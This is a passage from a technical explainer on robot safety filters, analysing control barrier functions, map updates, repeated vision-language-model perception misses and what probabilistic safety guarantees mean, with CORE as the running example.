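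These fractions don't behave like probabilities. All 34 points in the example come from one image and one answer by the VLM, so they are closer to one independent observation than to 34. A cell whose only point is a noisy, unsafe one has a safe fraction of zero. This may be how depth noise produces phantom obstacles, one of which blocked CORE in a simulated run. Depth errors can also move a real boundary. Spot's depth readings are sparse and noisy, so the researchers use a second AI model, DepthAnythingV3, to predict a smooth depth image and scale it to fit the sensor's readings. If the scale is off by 5%, a sign 6 metres away ends up 0.3 metres from its true position, more than the width of a cell.

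The formula is undefined for a cell with no points, so a robot also needs a rule for unexplored floor. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (Paudel, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats the edge of the explored area as a separate boundary. The paper's small drone keeps 0.35 metres from both known obstacles and unmapped space, and it touched no obstacles in several indoor flights.

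### The barrier condition

Once the estimated safe set is on the map, CORE computes the signed distance $h(x)$ from the robot's position to the nearest edge of the set. This distance is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. A robot in the safe set, 2 metres from the edge of the closed area, has $h=2$.

To stay in the set, the robot has to keep $h$ from falling below zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the basic condition to work by Nagumo in the 1940s: if $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, a system stays in the set exactly when $\dot h\ge 0$ everywhere on the edge. But this permits a robot to drive at full speed until it reaches the edge and then requires it to stop instantly. The barrier condition makes the robot slow down earlier:

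$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. CORE uses $\alpha(h)=0.25h$. In one dimension, where $-\dot h$ is simply the speed of approach, this gives:

| Distance $h$ to the edge | What the condition permits |
|---|---|
| 2 m | Approach at up to 0.50 m/s |
| 1.4 m | Approach at up to 0.35 m/s |
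| 1 m | Approach at up to 0.25 m/s |
| 0.2 m | Approach at up to 0.05 m/s |
| 0 | No approach |
| −0.6 m (outside the set) | Only a return at 0.15 m/s or more |

CORE's robot has a top speed of 0.35 metres per second, so the filter doesn't intervene until the robot is within 1.4 metres of an edge.

We can check that the robot never crosses. The condition says $\dot h+0.25h\ge 0$, so the quantity $h\,e^{0.25t}$ never decreases, and therefore

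$$h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-0.25t}.$$

A robot that starts 1.4 metres away is still at least 11 centimetres away after ten seconds, and the bound never reaches zero.

The value 0.25 is a design choice, and its meaning depends on how $h$ is defined. Chen and Chandra define $h$ as a difference of squared distances, so an $\alpha$ of 0.25 permits a different speed in AlphaAdj than in CORE. Brunke and colleagues also adjust $\alpha$ to make a robot more cautious. Their robot arm normally uses $\alpha(h)=h^2$, but they switched to $\tfrac14h^2$ to show it approaching a boundary more carefully with a cup of water.

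### Finding the nearest permitted command

The filter controls the command $u$, so it needs the condition in terms of $u$. By the chain rule, $\dot h=\nabla h\cdot\dot x$, and the dynamics model gives $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$. The filter therefore solves

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha(h(x)).$$

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. CORE's enforcement step takes 0.04 seconds on average.

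For a robot that can move directly in any direction, there is a simple solution. Let $n=\nabla h$, which has length one and points straight away from the nearest edge. Then

$$u_{\text{safe}}=u_{\text{nom}}+\max\{0,\,-\alpha(h)-n\cdot u_{\text{nom}}\}\,n.$$

If the nominal command satisfies the condition, the added term is zero. Otherwise the filter removes only the excess speed towards the edge. Suppose the robot is 0.4 metres from the edge and the nominal controller commands 0.35 metres per second at 45 degrees to the edge, which is about 0.25 metres per second towards it and 0.25 along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the edge to 0.10 metres per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the robot begins to slide along the edge.

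Paudel and colleagues solve the corresponding problem with two boundaries by checking four cases: neither boundary restricts the motion, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. This takes so little computation that it runs alongside mapping and planning on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

### What the proof covers

Ames and colleagues prove that a system stays in the set if its controller always satisfies the barrier condition. For CORE, this means the robot stays in $\hat S$ if it starts there, the map doesn't change, the dynamics model is correct, and the optimisation has a solution at every moment. The last condition is easy to meet inside $\hat S$ because CORE's model lets the robot stand still, which always satisfies the barrier condition there.

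The proof has nothing to do with whether $\hat S$ matches the true safe set.

The theorem also requires a smooth $h$, but signed distance is not smooth everywhere. In the middle of an aisle, the nearest edge switches from the left side to the right, and the direction of $\nabla h$ flips. This problem looks fixable. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) uses a generalised theorem for functions with such kinks. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) describes another option, replacing the distance with a smooth function obtained by solving Poisson's equation over the free space. But that function is no longer a distance in metres, so $\alpha$ loses its simple reading as a speed limit.

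Neither remedy makes the map more precise. The map's cells are 0.2 metres wide, so a region's edge on the map can easily be 10 centimetres from its actual edge, and the robot can get closer than that to the edge.

### When the map changes under the robot

CORE redraws its map while the robot is moving, which the barrier proof does not account for. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore assume "safe initialisation", meaning that when the robot is in the safe set, a map update cannot classify its current position as unsafe. They add that this requires perception to identify an unsafe region before the robot enters it.

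These two statements are not equivalent. If the VLM never recognises the wet-floor sign, no update declares the robot's position unsafe, so the assumption holds as written even while the robot drives across the wet floor. Only the second statement, that perception must find the hazard first, rules this out.

*Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Control Barrier Functions for Safety* (2023) separates the two requirements on the perceived safe set. At each update, the perceived set must lie entirely inside the true safe set, and it must contain the robot's position if the robot is truly safe. Together, these requirements support a proof by induction. If the robot stays in the perceived set until the next update, it is truly safe at that moment, so the new perceived set contains it, and the argument repeats. A missed hazard violates the first requirement because the perceived set then includes dangerous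 floor.

The assumption in CORE can fail when the VLM detects a hazard late. Suppose a robot has driven 0.6 metres into the area around a wet-floor sign when the VLM recognises the sign. On the old map, the nearest edge was 2 metres away. After the update, $h$ drops from 2 to −0.6, although the robot has hardly moved. The barrier condition limits how fast the robot's own motion can reduce $h$, but it cannot limit a drop caused by a map update.

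The condition still requires the robot to head for the nearest edge at 0.15 metres per second or more, since $\alpha(-0.6)=-0.15$. Ames and colleagues count this return to the set as a practical advantage of the method. However, the required speed falls as the robot nears the edge, so a robot moving at the minimum rate would still be 5 centimetres inside the hazard after ten seconds. The formula for $\nabla h$ in the CORE paper is correct inside the safe set, but outside it the sign has to be reversed, or the filter would steer the robot deeper into the hazard. This may be only a slip in the paper, since the code could handle the sign correctly.

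Going to the nearest edge isn't always sensible. A robot more than halfway through a narrow barrier of cones is closest to the far side, so the filter would push it into the closed area. Stopping and calling a person might be better there, but a robot that stops in the path of a forklift is still in danger.

In CORE itself, such jumps should be rare because the system discards all points within 3 metres of the robot. The VLM and the grounding step together take about 5.1 seconds, in which the robot covers at most 1.8 metres. On average, then, a newly marked hazard is at least 1.2 metres ahead when it appears on the map, which leaves the filter enough room. But discarding nearby points can also leave hazards off the map. If the VLM first recognises a sign from 2.5 metres away, at most the far part of the area around it is added. The assumption still holds in that case, but only because the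 late detection changes the map so little. At full speed, the robot crosses the useful range from 7 to 3 metres in 11.4 seconds, which is enough for two or three images.

### Preparing for a late detection

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) addresses the general problem and suggests either checking at each update that the robot is in the new set or keeping an extra margin beforehand. Checking detects the problem but doesn't solve it, and a margin helps only with unexpected changes smaller than the margin.

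*Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) calculates how large a sudden change in belief a safety margin can cover when the robot represents possible objects as weighted guesses about their positions. If the tolerated risk is $\tau$ and the robot normally keeps to a stricter limit of $\tau-\epsilon$, the total weight of guesses in the danger zone can jump by up to $\ln\!\big(1+\epsilon/(1-\tau)\big)$ at an update without the risk exceeding $\tau$. With a tolerated risk of 10% and a stricter limit of 5%, that is about 0.054. The margin therefore covers small revisions to the guesses but not an object that suddenly appears in the danger zone with near certainty, which adds a weight close to 1.

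For moving hazards, *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (2024) enlarges each detected point by the distance the hazard could travel before the next map update. The quickest version that allows for a delay covers at least one extra update interval. This works with a fast sensor, but CORE's updates are 5.1 seconds apart. A person walking at 1 metre per second could cover 10.2 metres in two intervals, which is farther than CORE's map extends ahead, so the robot could hardly move in a building with people in it.

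A robot can also prepare several fallback manoeuvres, such as braking, reversing or turning into a side room. The filter in *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates these and uses one that stays safe on the current map for the next few seconds. In the simulated hospital used for testing, stretchers fill the corridor and move at 3.0 metres per second, slightly faster than the robot can. Stopping blocks the stretchers and retreating only delays the encounter, so the robot has to enter a room. It reached its goal safely in 86 of 100 cases and collided or ran out of permitted commands in 12. With the best rival filter, it reached the goal safely in 14. The researchers state that safety on the current map does not guarantee safety after the next map update. When no manoeuvre qualifies, the robot uses the one with the largest safety margin as a best effort.

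Designers have to decide what the robot does when the optimisation has no solution, and some choices defeat the purpose of a filter. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a system for robot arms in which the arm then carries out the original, unfiltered command. Agarwal acknowledges this and presents the results as empirical, not as a guarantee. The filter reduced collisions with moving objects from 66% to 27% of simulated episodes.

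### Time steps, momentum and rules that are not places

The barrier proof assumes that the robot corrects its command continuously, but CORE corrects it only every 0.1 seconds. This matters little at the robot's speed. A robot heading straight for an edge at the permitted speed covers 2.5% of the remaining distance $h$ in each step. Even if the filter froze and the robot kept its last command, it would need at least four seconds to reach the edge from any distance, because $h/(0.25h)=4$. Near a corner, where another edge may be close, the robot could cross an edge within one step only if it were already within 3.5 centimetres of one.

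Momentum is a more serious limit, because CORE's model assumes the robot can change its velocity instantly. That is a fair approximation at 0.35 metres per second, but the hospital robot that Kim, Okamoto and colleagues simulated can travel at 2.85 metres per second and brake at 1.7 metres per second squared, so it needs about 2.4 metres to stop. If a hazard appears 2 metres ahead, no command can keep the robot out of it. Its state has to include velocity, and a barrier that depends only on position no longer works directly, because the command changes the acceleration and has no immediate effect on $\dot h$. Extensions of the theory handle this case, but Ravichandran and colleagues leave fast driving to future work.

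Unlike CORE, the system by Feng, Zhang and Bansal also supports speed limits, such as "move slowly near the sofa". It measures how far the robot's speed is below the limit and treats this margin like a distance to a boundary. In simulation, with perfect sensing, their robot obeyed such speed rules in 93% of runs, compared with 17% for a filter that only avoided obstacles. Brunke and colleagues also limit rotation, and their filter cut the arm's median turning speed by 75% when it held a cup of water.

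This flexibility makes safety less certain in both systems. Brunke and colleagues treat the rotation rule as a penalty in the optimisation, so the arm may tilt the cup if the other constraints leave no better option. Feng, Zhang and Bansal replace the barrier condition with a search through 50 sampled command sequences at a time, which they say cannot formally guarantee that a safe command will still exist at the next step.

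## Perceptual uncertainty and why errors repeat from one image to the next

When CORE's VLM misses a hazard, it may correct the mistake using later images, depending on what caused it. If the cause is still present when the robot looks again, the next answer will probably be wrong too.

### Unsafe errors and overcautious ones

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) divides the perception errors of automated vehicles into Type I errors, which make a situation look more dangerous than it is, and Type II errors, which make it look less dangerous. Every stage of a contextual safety system can produce both types.

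| Where the error arises | Unsafe form | Overcautious form |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the rule | The VLM takes a row of cones for scattered clutter | The VLM takes two cones beside an entrance for a barrier |
| Finding and placing the object | The segmentation model misses a cone, or the depth readings put it too far away | Depth noise puts a phantom obstacle on the map |
| Tracking the robot's own position | The map shows a remembered hazard farther away than it is | The map shows a remembered hazard closer than it is |
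| Answering in time | The rule arrives after the robot has entered the area | The rule stays on the map after somebody has removed the sign |

Errors in the robot's estimate of its own position mostly affect hazards that have left the camera's view. The robot places a visible hazard at about the right distance even if its odometry is wrong, because the camera measures distance from the robot itself. But once a sign 6 metres away is out of view, a 3 degree odometry error in a turn shifts the sign's estimated position by about 0.3 metres relative to the robot. Such errors tend to accumulate as the robot drives.

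Some causes of delay also persist from one image to the next. CORE's grounding step takes 0.75 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 seconds, because the time depends on how many rules the software has to ground. It therefore tends to take longer in a cluttered scene, which may well contain more hazards. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports timing errors for a system that recognises roadworks and adjusts a car's speed. Its advisories started 2.7 seconds too early or too late on average, but the median error was 1.3 seconds, so a few large errors raised the average. At 90 kilometres per hour, a car covers 68 metres in 2.7 seconds. A late advisory is more dangerous than an early one because it lets the car enter the roadworks too fast.

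Overcautious errors can be harmful. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car that brakes hard for a "ghost", an obstacle that isn't there, may be hit by the car behind. A robot moving at 0.35 metres per second rarely risks such a collision, but it can still block an emergency exit by stopping.

### Noise and ignorance

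Noise is random variation from one measurement to the next, and it averages out. Suppose the depth readings for a cone scatter around the true distance with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If their errors are independent, the average of nine readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. But if the depth scale is off by 5%, averaging more readings won't remove that error. It comes from a lack of knowledge, in this case about the correct scale. Researchers often call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

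A VLM can make either kind of mistake. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate several causes. They asked four VLMs, including Gemma 3 12B, factual questions about things in pictures. To check whether a model recognised the thing, such as a particular moth, they asked yes-or-no questions using its right name and three wrong ones. The model passed only if it answered yes to the right name and no to all the others. If it passed but had answered the factual question wrongly, they asked that question again with the name included. A correct answer then meant that the model had stored the fact but had failed to retrieve it when given the picture without the name. They also degraded clear images step by step until the model no longer recognised the things in them.

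These failures need different remedies, such as providing a clearer image, helping with recognition or supplying a missing fact. When the researchers predicted the type of failure from the model's internal activity and applied the matching remedy, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. The pictures showed subjects such as celebrities, landmarks, plants and animals, so the size of the gain may not carry over to hazards, but the distinction between types of failure should. For example, driving closer helps if a warning sign is too small in the image, but not if the VLM has never learned what the symbol on the sign means.

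*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies compressed models, describes two more failures that could easily repeat. In "object blindness", the model fails to identify a prominent object. In "prior bias", it gives an answer that would be plausible for that type of scene, whatever the image contains. A VLM that calls a hospital corridor safe because hospital corridors usually are will tend to do so in every image of the corridor. Either failure could explain CORE's missed wet-floor sign, but one wrong answer is not enough to tell which.

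### When confidence is a probability

It would help if the VLM could indicate when it was likely to be wrong. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a VLM reports 90% confidence in each of 200 answers, but only 150 are correct. For images like those, a reported confidence of 90% corresponds to 75% accuracy. Until someone compares the VLM's answers with the correct ones, its reported confidence may be wrong, just as its answers may be.

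The problem may get worse with poor images. Vo and colleagues cite one study in which VLMs rarely flagged degraded medical images as poor, even when prompted to, and another in which VLMs gave overconfident wrong answers about degraded charts. The same caution applies to the digit probabilities in AlphaAdj.

Calibration also holds only on average. Suppose a VLM is right 95% of the time in warehouses and 75% of the time in hospitals, and the test images come equally from both. If it always reports 85% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on the test but overconfident in hospitals. Basic conformal prediction has a similar limit, because its coverage is an average over cases like those used for calibration. Even a correct probability for each answer does not determine how likely several wrong answers in a row are.

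### Three misses in a row

CORE's guarantee assumes a 25% chance of missing a hazard in a single look. If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is $0.25^3$, or about 1.6%.

Now suppose that hazards differ. The VLM misses one hazard in five 90% of the time, perhaps because the sign is of an unfamiliar type, and it misses each of the others 8.75% of the time. The average miss rate is unchanged:

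$$0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.0875=0.25.$$

But the chance of three misses in a row is now

$$0.2\times 0.9^3+0.8\times 0.0875^3\approx 0.146,$$

which is about nine times as high. If the VLM always misses the same quarter of hazards and always finds the rest, the chance is 25%, however often the robot looks.

| How the misses arise | One look | Three looks | Ten looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 25% | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
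| One hazard in five is hard | 25% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| The same hazards every time | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A test that uses one image of each hazard gives 25% in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them. In general, if $q$ is the miss rate for a particular hazard, the chance of missing a randomly chosen hazard $k$ times in a row is the average of $q^k$. This is never lower than the $k$th power of the average miss rate, and the gap grows as miss rates vary more between hazards. In the middle case, the robot would need 24 looks to reduce the risk to 1.6%. At CORE's speed of about 4.4 seconds per answer, that would take nearly two minutes, but the robot gets only two or three looks while a hazard is in its useful range.

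In the middle case, a hazard that has been missed once has a 72% chance of being one of the hard ones, so the chance of missing it on the next look rises from 25% to 67%. Researchers could test for repeated errors by taking several images of each hazard and comparing the miss rate after a miss with the overall miss rate. If the two are about equal, treating successive looks as independent is at least plausible. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a hazard that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next, but the miss rate they report is an average over 100 images.

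Without such data, a safety analysis can assume the worst possible dependence between errors. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, consider a car that makes several distance estimates as it approaches a stationary object. The car collides only if every estimate is too long for the brakes to engage in time. Under the worst-case assumption, the probability that every estimate is too long equals the failure rate of the best single estimate, so the other estimates add nothing to the safety argument.

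In the researchers' example, the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres, and the car meets fewer than one object per 100 kilometres. To meet the target, it can fail to brake for at most one object in a thousand. Under worst-case dependence, at least one of the estimates has to be that reliable alone, whereas three independent estimates could each fail one time in ten. The researchers expect errors in neighbouring frames to be positively correlated, though they don't measure this. They assume worst-case dependence when arguing that a system is safe. To argue that a system is unsafe, they assume independence, because a system that fails even under this favourable assumption is hard to defend as safe.

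### Evidence from automated driving

Most research on repeated misses comes from self-driving cars, and the main experiments are several years old. In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) connected the Apollo driving software to a simulator and replaced its perception with a model designed to produce errors. In one set of tests, the car followed another vehicle to a red light. The lead vehicle randomly disappeared from the software's view and reappeared, and the researchers varied the fraction of time it was visible and the typical length of each gap.

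The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even when it detected the other vehicle fairly rarely. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres during a gap of 0.1 seconds, but 75 metres during a gap of 5 seconds.

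Short gaps caused failures in tests where a pedestrian crossed the road. The software sometimes lost track of the person between frames and treated the next detection as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50%, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it didn't predict the crossing and didn't brake. For a robot near a wet-floor sign, the length of the gaps probably matters most, but frequent short gaps could also be dangerous near a walking person.

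An average error rate hides these differences. Oboril and colleagues give the example of a system that misses an object in 500 of 1,000 frames. This could be one continuous miss of 500 frames or 100 separate misses of five frames each. The error rate is 50% either way, but the long miss is far more dangerous. Their model counts every frame separately, and they leave the duration of errors to future work. Their data contain some evidence that misses cluster. In 25,200 frames of laser-scanner (lidar) recordings, they found 17 frames with severe misses, which belonged to three events. That is a very small sample, and some clustering is inevitable because dangerous situations themselves last for several frames.

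Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, explain why some errors repeat and others don't. They consider a car that is waiting to turn left and misjudges the position of an oncoming car. They argue that errors caused by rain can be treated as independent from one frame to the next, whereas an error caused by the oncoming car's reflective paint will recur in every frame. They propose measuring the error rate separately for each condition, calculating the chance of a dangerous sequence within that condition, and weighting the result by how often the condition occurs. The three-miss calculation above has the same structure.

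Whether misses repeat from one image to the next matters more when it takes more of them in a row to cause harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead of an automated vehicle. The vehicle's software stops tracking the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred in 10% of images, the chance of 14 in a row would be $10^{-14}$. But if one car in a thousand is of a kind that the detector misses in 99% of images, the chance is about 9 in 10,000, nearly all of it from those rare cars.

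Missed detections also cluster in newer work. *Following the Flow* (2026) tests methods for detecting small objects with event cameras, which record changes in brightness. The older methods it compares often detected an object in short bursts separated by periods with few detections. The paper reports the longest run of misses for each object, which robot studies could also do.

Average accuracy is much better than in the early driving studies. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) reports that recent multimodal models usually detect the objects in a picture accurately, while earlier models made many more detection errors. This improvement doesn't show that the remaining misses are independent. Better models may mainly remove the easy errors, in which case a larger share of the remaining misses would fall on hazards that the model nearly always gets wrong.

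### Sensors that fail together

Using sensors that fail for different reasons is an older answer to repeated errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems, each of which decides whether a situation is dangerous, and a majority vote between them. The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. They call the errors of two subsystems approximately independent if

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]\le c\,\Pr[\text{one fails}]\,\Pr[\text{the other fails}]$$

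for some modest constant $c$. If each subsystem has a probability of at most $p$ per hour of missing a danger, and likewise of reporting a ghost, the vote makes a dangerous error with probability at most $6cp^2$. With $p=10^{-5}$ and $c=1$, this is $6\times10^{-10}$, which meets their target of one error per billion hours. Developers could then test each subsystem on about 100,000 hours of driving, when a direct test of the whole would take about a billion.

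How much this helps depends entirely on $c$. If $c$ is 100, the bound is 60 times the target. If two subsystems always fail together, $c$ is $1/p$, or 100,000, and the vote can fail as often as either of them. The test data can hardly show how often failures coincide, because each subsystem would fail only about once in 100,000 hours.

So the argument for a small $c$ has to rest on the physics of the sensors. Radar works in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can confuse it, and cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it makes cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there, so the two rarely make the same type of error.

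This argument doesn't cover strong light, which overexposes a camera and saturates a lidar at the same time. In later tests, reported in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), strong light significantly increased safety violations in systems that combine the two sensors. These systems usually coped with a camera that had shifted out of position, but a shifted lidar was among the most harmful faults. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using sensors that work on different principles can reduce common causes of failure but not eliminate them, so risk assessments have to model the dependence between sensor failures.

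In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) add to weather and light other shared causes of error: hardware, calibration and software faults, as well as combinations of faults, which they say earlier research has barely catalogued. They also note that combining sensors can mask a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. A car may then have lost its redundancy without any visible change in how it drives. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

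By that standard, CORE has little redundancy. Its colour images and depth readings come from the same camera, and on Spot the depth estimates also depend on the colour image, so glare could make the robot both misidentify a hazard and misjudge its position. Adding a lidar would help with position but much less with recognition, because a lidar can detect a folding sign on the floor but usually can't detect the warning printed on it.

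### Which further looks help

More frames from almost the same position mainly reduce noise. *TRIM* (2026) tests a monitor meant to flag a 3D object detector's errors. When catching 95% of the errors, the single-frame version had a false-alarm rate of 83%, and the eight-frame version's rate was still 77%. At 99%, every version's rate was above 91%.

Another viewpoint can remove causes of repeated errors, such as glare, an obstructed view or an awkward angle. In the earlier example, suppose moving sideways before the third look lowers the robot's miss rate for the hard hazards from 90% to 50%. The chance of three misses falls from 14.6% to about 8.2%. From the original position, the robot would need about nine looks to make missing the hazard every time that unlikely. A robot that drives straight at a sign gets a larger image of it each time, but the angle and the lighting may hardly change.

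Adding a different VLM helps if its gaps are different, but two VLMs may well share gaps because developers train them on similar material. Vo and colleagues cite a comparison of 16 VLMs that did well on Western concepts but poorly on concepts from Asia and Africa. If a warning sign is rare in both models' training data, the second VLM may also be wrong about it. Giving the model a catalogue of standard warning signs would address that gap directly, without requiring any knowledge of the building.

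Each of these remedies also adds opportunities for false alarms. If the robot treats any single detection as a hazard, and each look has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, three looks produce at least one false alarm 14% of the time. Requiring two detections out of three reduces this to 0.7%, but the robot then ignores a real hazard detected in only one look.

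## What a probabilistic safety guarantee says

Suppose the makers of a delivery robot promise that it is "90% safe". This could mean at least four things, and a robot can meet one of these standards while falling far short of another.

| Meaning of "90% safe" | What the 90% counts | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe at each step | Single time steps | A fresh 10% risk every tenth of a second |
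| Safe throughout a run | Whole runs, from start to finish | At least one violation in one run out of ten |
| Safe on average over a long time | Time spent in the safe set | A violation in every run, if each is brief |
| Safe in new environments | Buildings | One building in ten where the robot fails every time |

### From one step to a whole run

In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot walks through a narrow corridor. At every step, its filter ensures at least a 90% chance that the robot will still be safe after the next one. Over 20 steps, the guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is

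$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12.$$

Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so a 90% guarantee per step becomes a 12% guarantee for two seconds of walking. The simulated robot left the corridor far less often than the permitted 88% of the time, which suggests that the filter was more cautious than its guarantee required. A 90% guarantee for the full two seconds would require cutting the risk per step to about 0.5%, and for a one-minute run at the same step rate, the risk per step would have to be below 0.02%.

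Multiplying like this is valid only if the 90% applies from every safe position the robot might have reached. If we know only that 90% of runs are safe at any given step, the share of runs that stay safe throughout could be anywhere from 90% down to zero. The same tenth of the runs might be unsafe at every step, or a different tenth might be unsafe at each step, so that every run has failed once after ten steps.

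Adding the risks avoids this problem because the chance of any failure is at most their sum, however the failures depend on each other. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method for a robot that must estimate its context. If the estimate is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, and each of $n$ steps adds a risk of at most $q$, the total risk is at most $\alpha+nq$. With $\alpha=5\%$ and $q=0.5\%$, this limit is 10% for 10 steps, 15% for 20 and 100% for 190, which guarantees nothing. The context error counts only once because the context stays the same throughout.

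A joint chance constraint limits the risk over a whole run. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes how a controller that minimises average cost over all runs can take unsafe shortcuts up to the permitted risk, because these often have a low cost. Their method minimises the cost of the safe runs only, since the battery power a quadcopter saves doesn't matter if it crashes.

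### Averages over time and over buildings

Suppose every run lasts 100 seconds and the robot is unsafe only on a wet floor. If it spends 10 seconds of each run on the wet floor, it is safe 90% of the time, but no run is safe from start to finish. If it instead spends one run in ten entirely on the wet floor and avoids it in the others, it is still safe 90% of the time, but 90% of the runs are safe from start to finish.

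*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) limits the expected number of violations in a plan. This number is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation, so keeping it below 0.1 keeps that probability below 10%. But the limit can be much stricter than necessary. If 5% of runs enter a hazard and each of those stays there for ten steps, the expected number of violations is 0.5, even though 95% of runs are safe.

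An average over buildings can hide a similar difference. Suppose one robot fails in 10% of its runs in every building, independently each time, and another always fails in one building out of ten and never fails elsewhere. For a single run in a randomly chosen building, both are 90% safe. Over ten runs in one randomly chosen building, the first has only a 35% chance of avoiding failure, while the second still has a 90% chance, though all of its failures fall on the same tenth of buildings.

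Ravichandran and colleagues state their guarantee for CORE as safe traversal of 90% of trajectories. They designed the guarantee to aggregate over contexts and environments, so it combines safety throughout a run with safety across environments and does not include a figure for any particular building.

### What is random, and which set is safe

A probability also needs a source of randomness, which in the corridor example is the robot's motion. The positions of the walls are given, so the robot's estimate of the safe set is the same as the true one. CORE's motion model has no randomness, and the main uncertainty is which hazards the robot has failed to detect. To cover those hazards, a 90% figure must refer to the true safe set, not the estimated one.

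The data used to set a safety margin can be random as well. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the calibration data, the chance of violating any constraint during one planning horizon is at most $\varepsilon$. If $\beta$ is 1% and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, at most about one calibration set in a hundred gives a margin with more than a 10% chance of a violation. A team with only one calibration set can't tell from the guarantee whether theirs is one of these. The theorem also assumes that the robot follows one plan to the end of its horizon, so it doesn't directly give the risk for a long run with repeated replanning.

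### Certainty within a known error

We can avoid probabilities altogether if we know how large the errors can get. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, consider a robot that estimates its state from camera images. Its estimate $\hat x$ may be wrong, but never by more than a known distance $\epsilon$, which can differ from image to image. They tighten the ordinary barrier condition to

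$$\nabla h(\hat x)\cdot\big(f(\hat x)+g(\hat x)u\big)-\epsilon\,\big(L_1+L_2+L_3\|u\|\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(\hat x)).$$

The constants $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ limit how quickly $\nabla h\cdot f$, $\alpha(h)$ and $\nabla h\cdot g$, the parts of the ordinary condition, can change with the state. The true state is within $\epsilon$ of the estimate, so moving from the estimate to the true state can worsen the condition by at most the amount subtracted. If the tightened condition holds at the estimate, the ordinary one holds at the true state, and the usual proof applies.

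For a robot that controls its velocity directly and approaches a straight edge, $L_1$ and $L_3$ are zero. With CORE's setting of $\alpha(h)=0.25h$, $L_2$ is 0.25, and the condition reduces to

$$\text{speed of approach}\ \le\ 0.25\,(\hat h-\epsilon),$$

where $\hat h$ is the estimated distance to the edge. Suppose the position error is at most 0.3 metres. At an estimated distance of 1 metre, the robot may approach at 0.175 metres per second instead of 0.25, and at 0.3 metres it has to stop. The effect is the same as enlarging the hazard by 0.3 metres on every side.

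Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway. When they shifted its tilt reading by a constant 0.2, the ordinary filter let it leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. The robust filter also succeeded when a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the position and tilt from a camera. The largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the filter's assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem didn't strictly cover it. Getting a reliable error bound $\epsilon$ is hard in general, because it must hold at every state, whereas most analyses of machine learning deal with average error.

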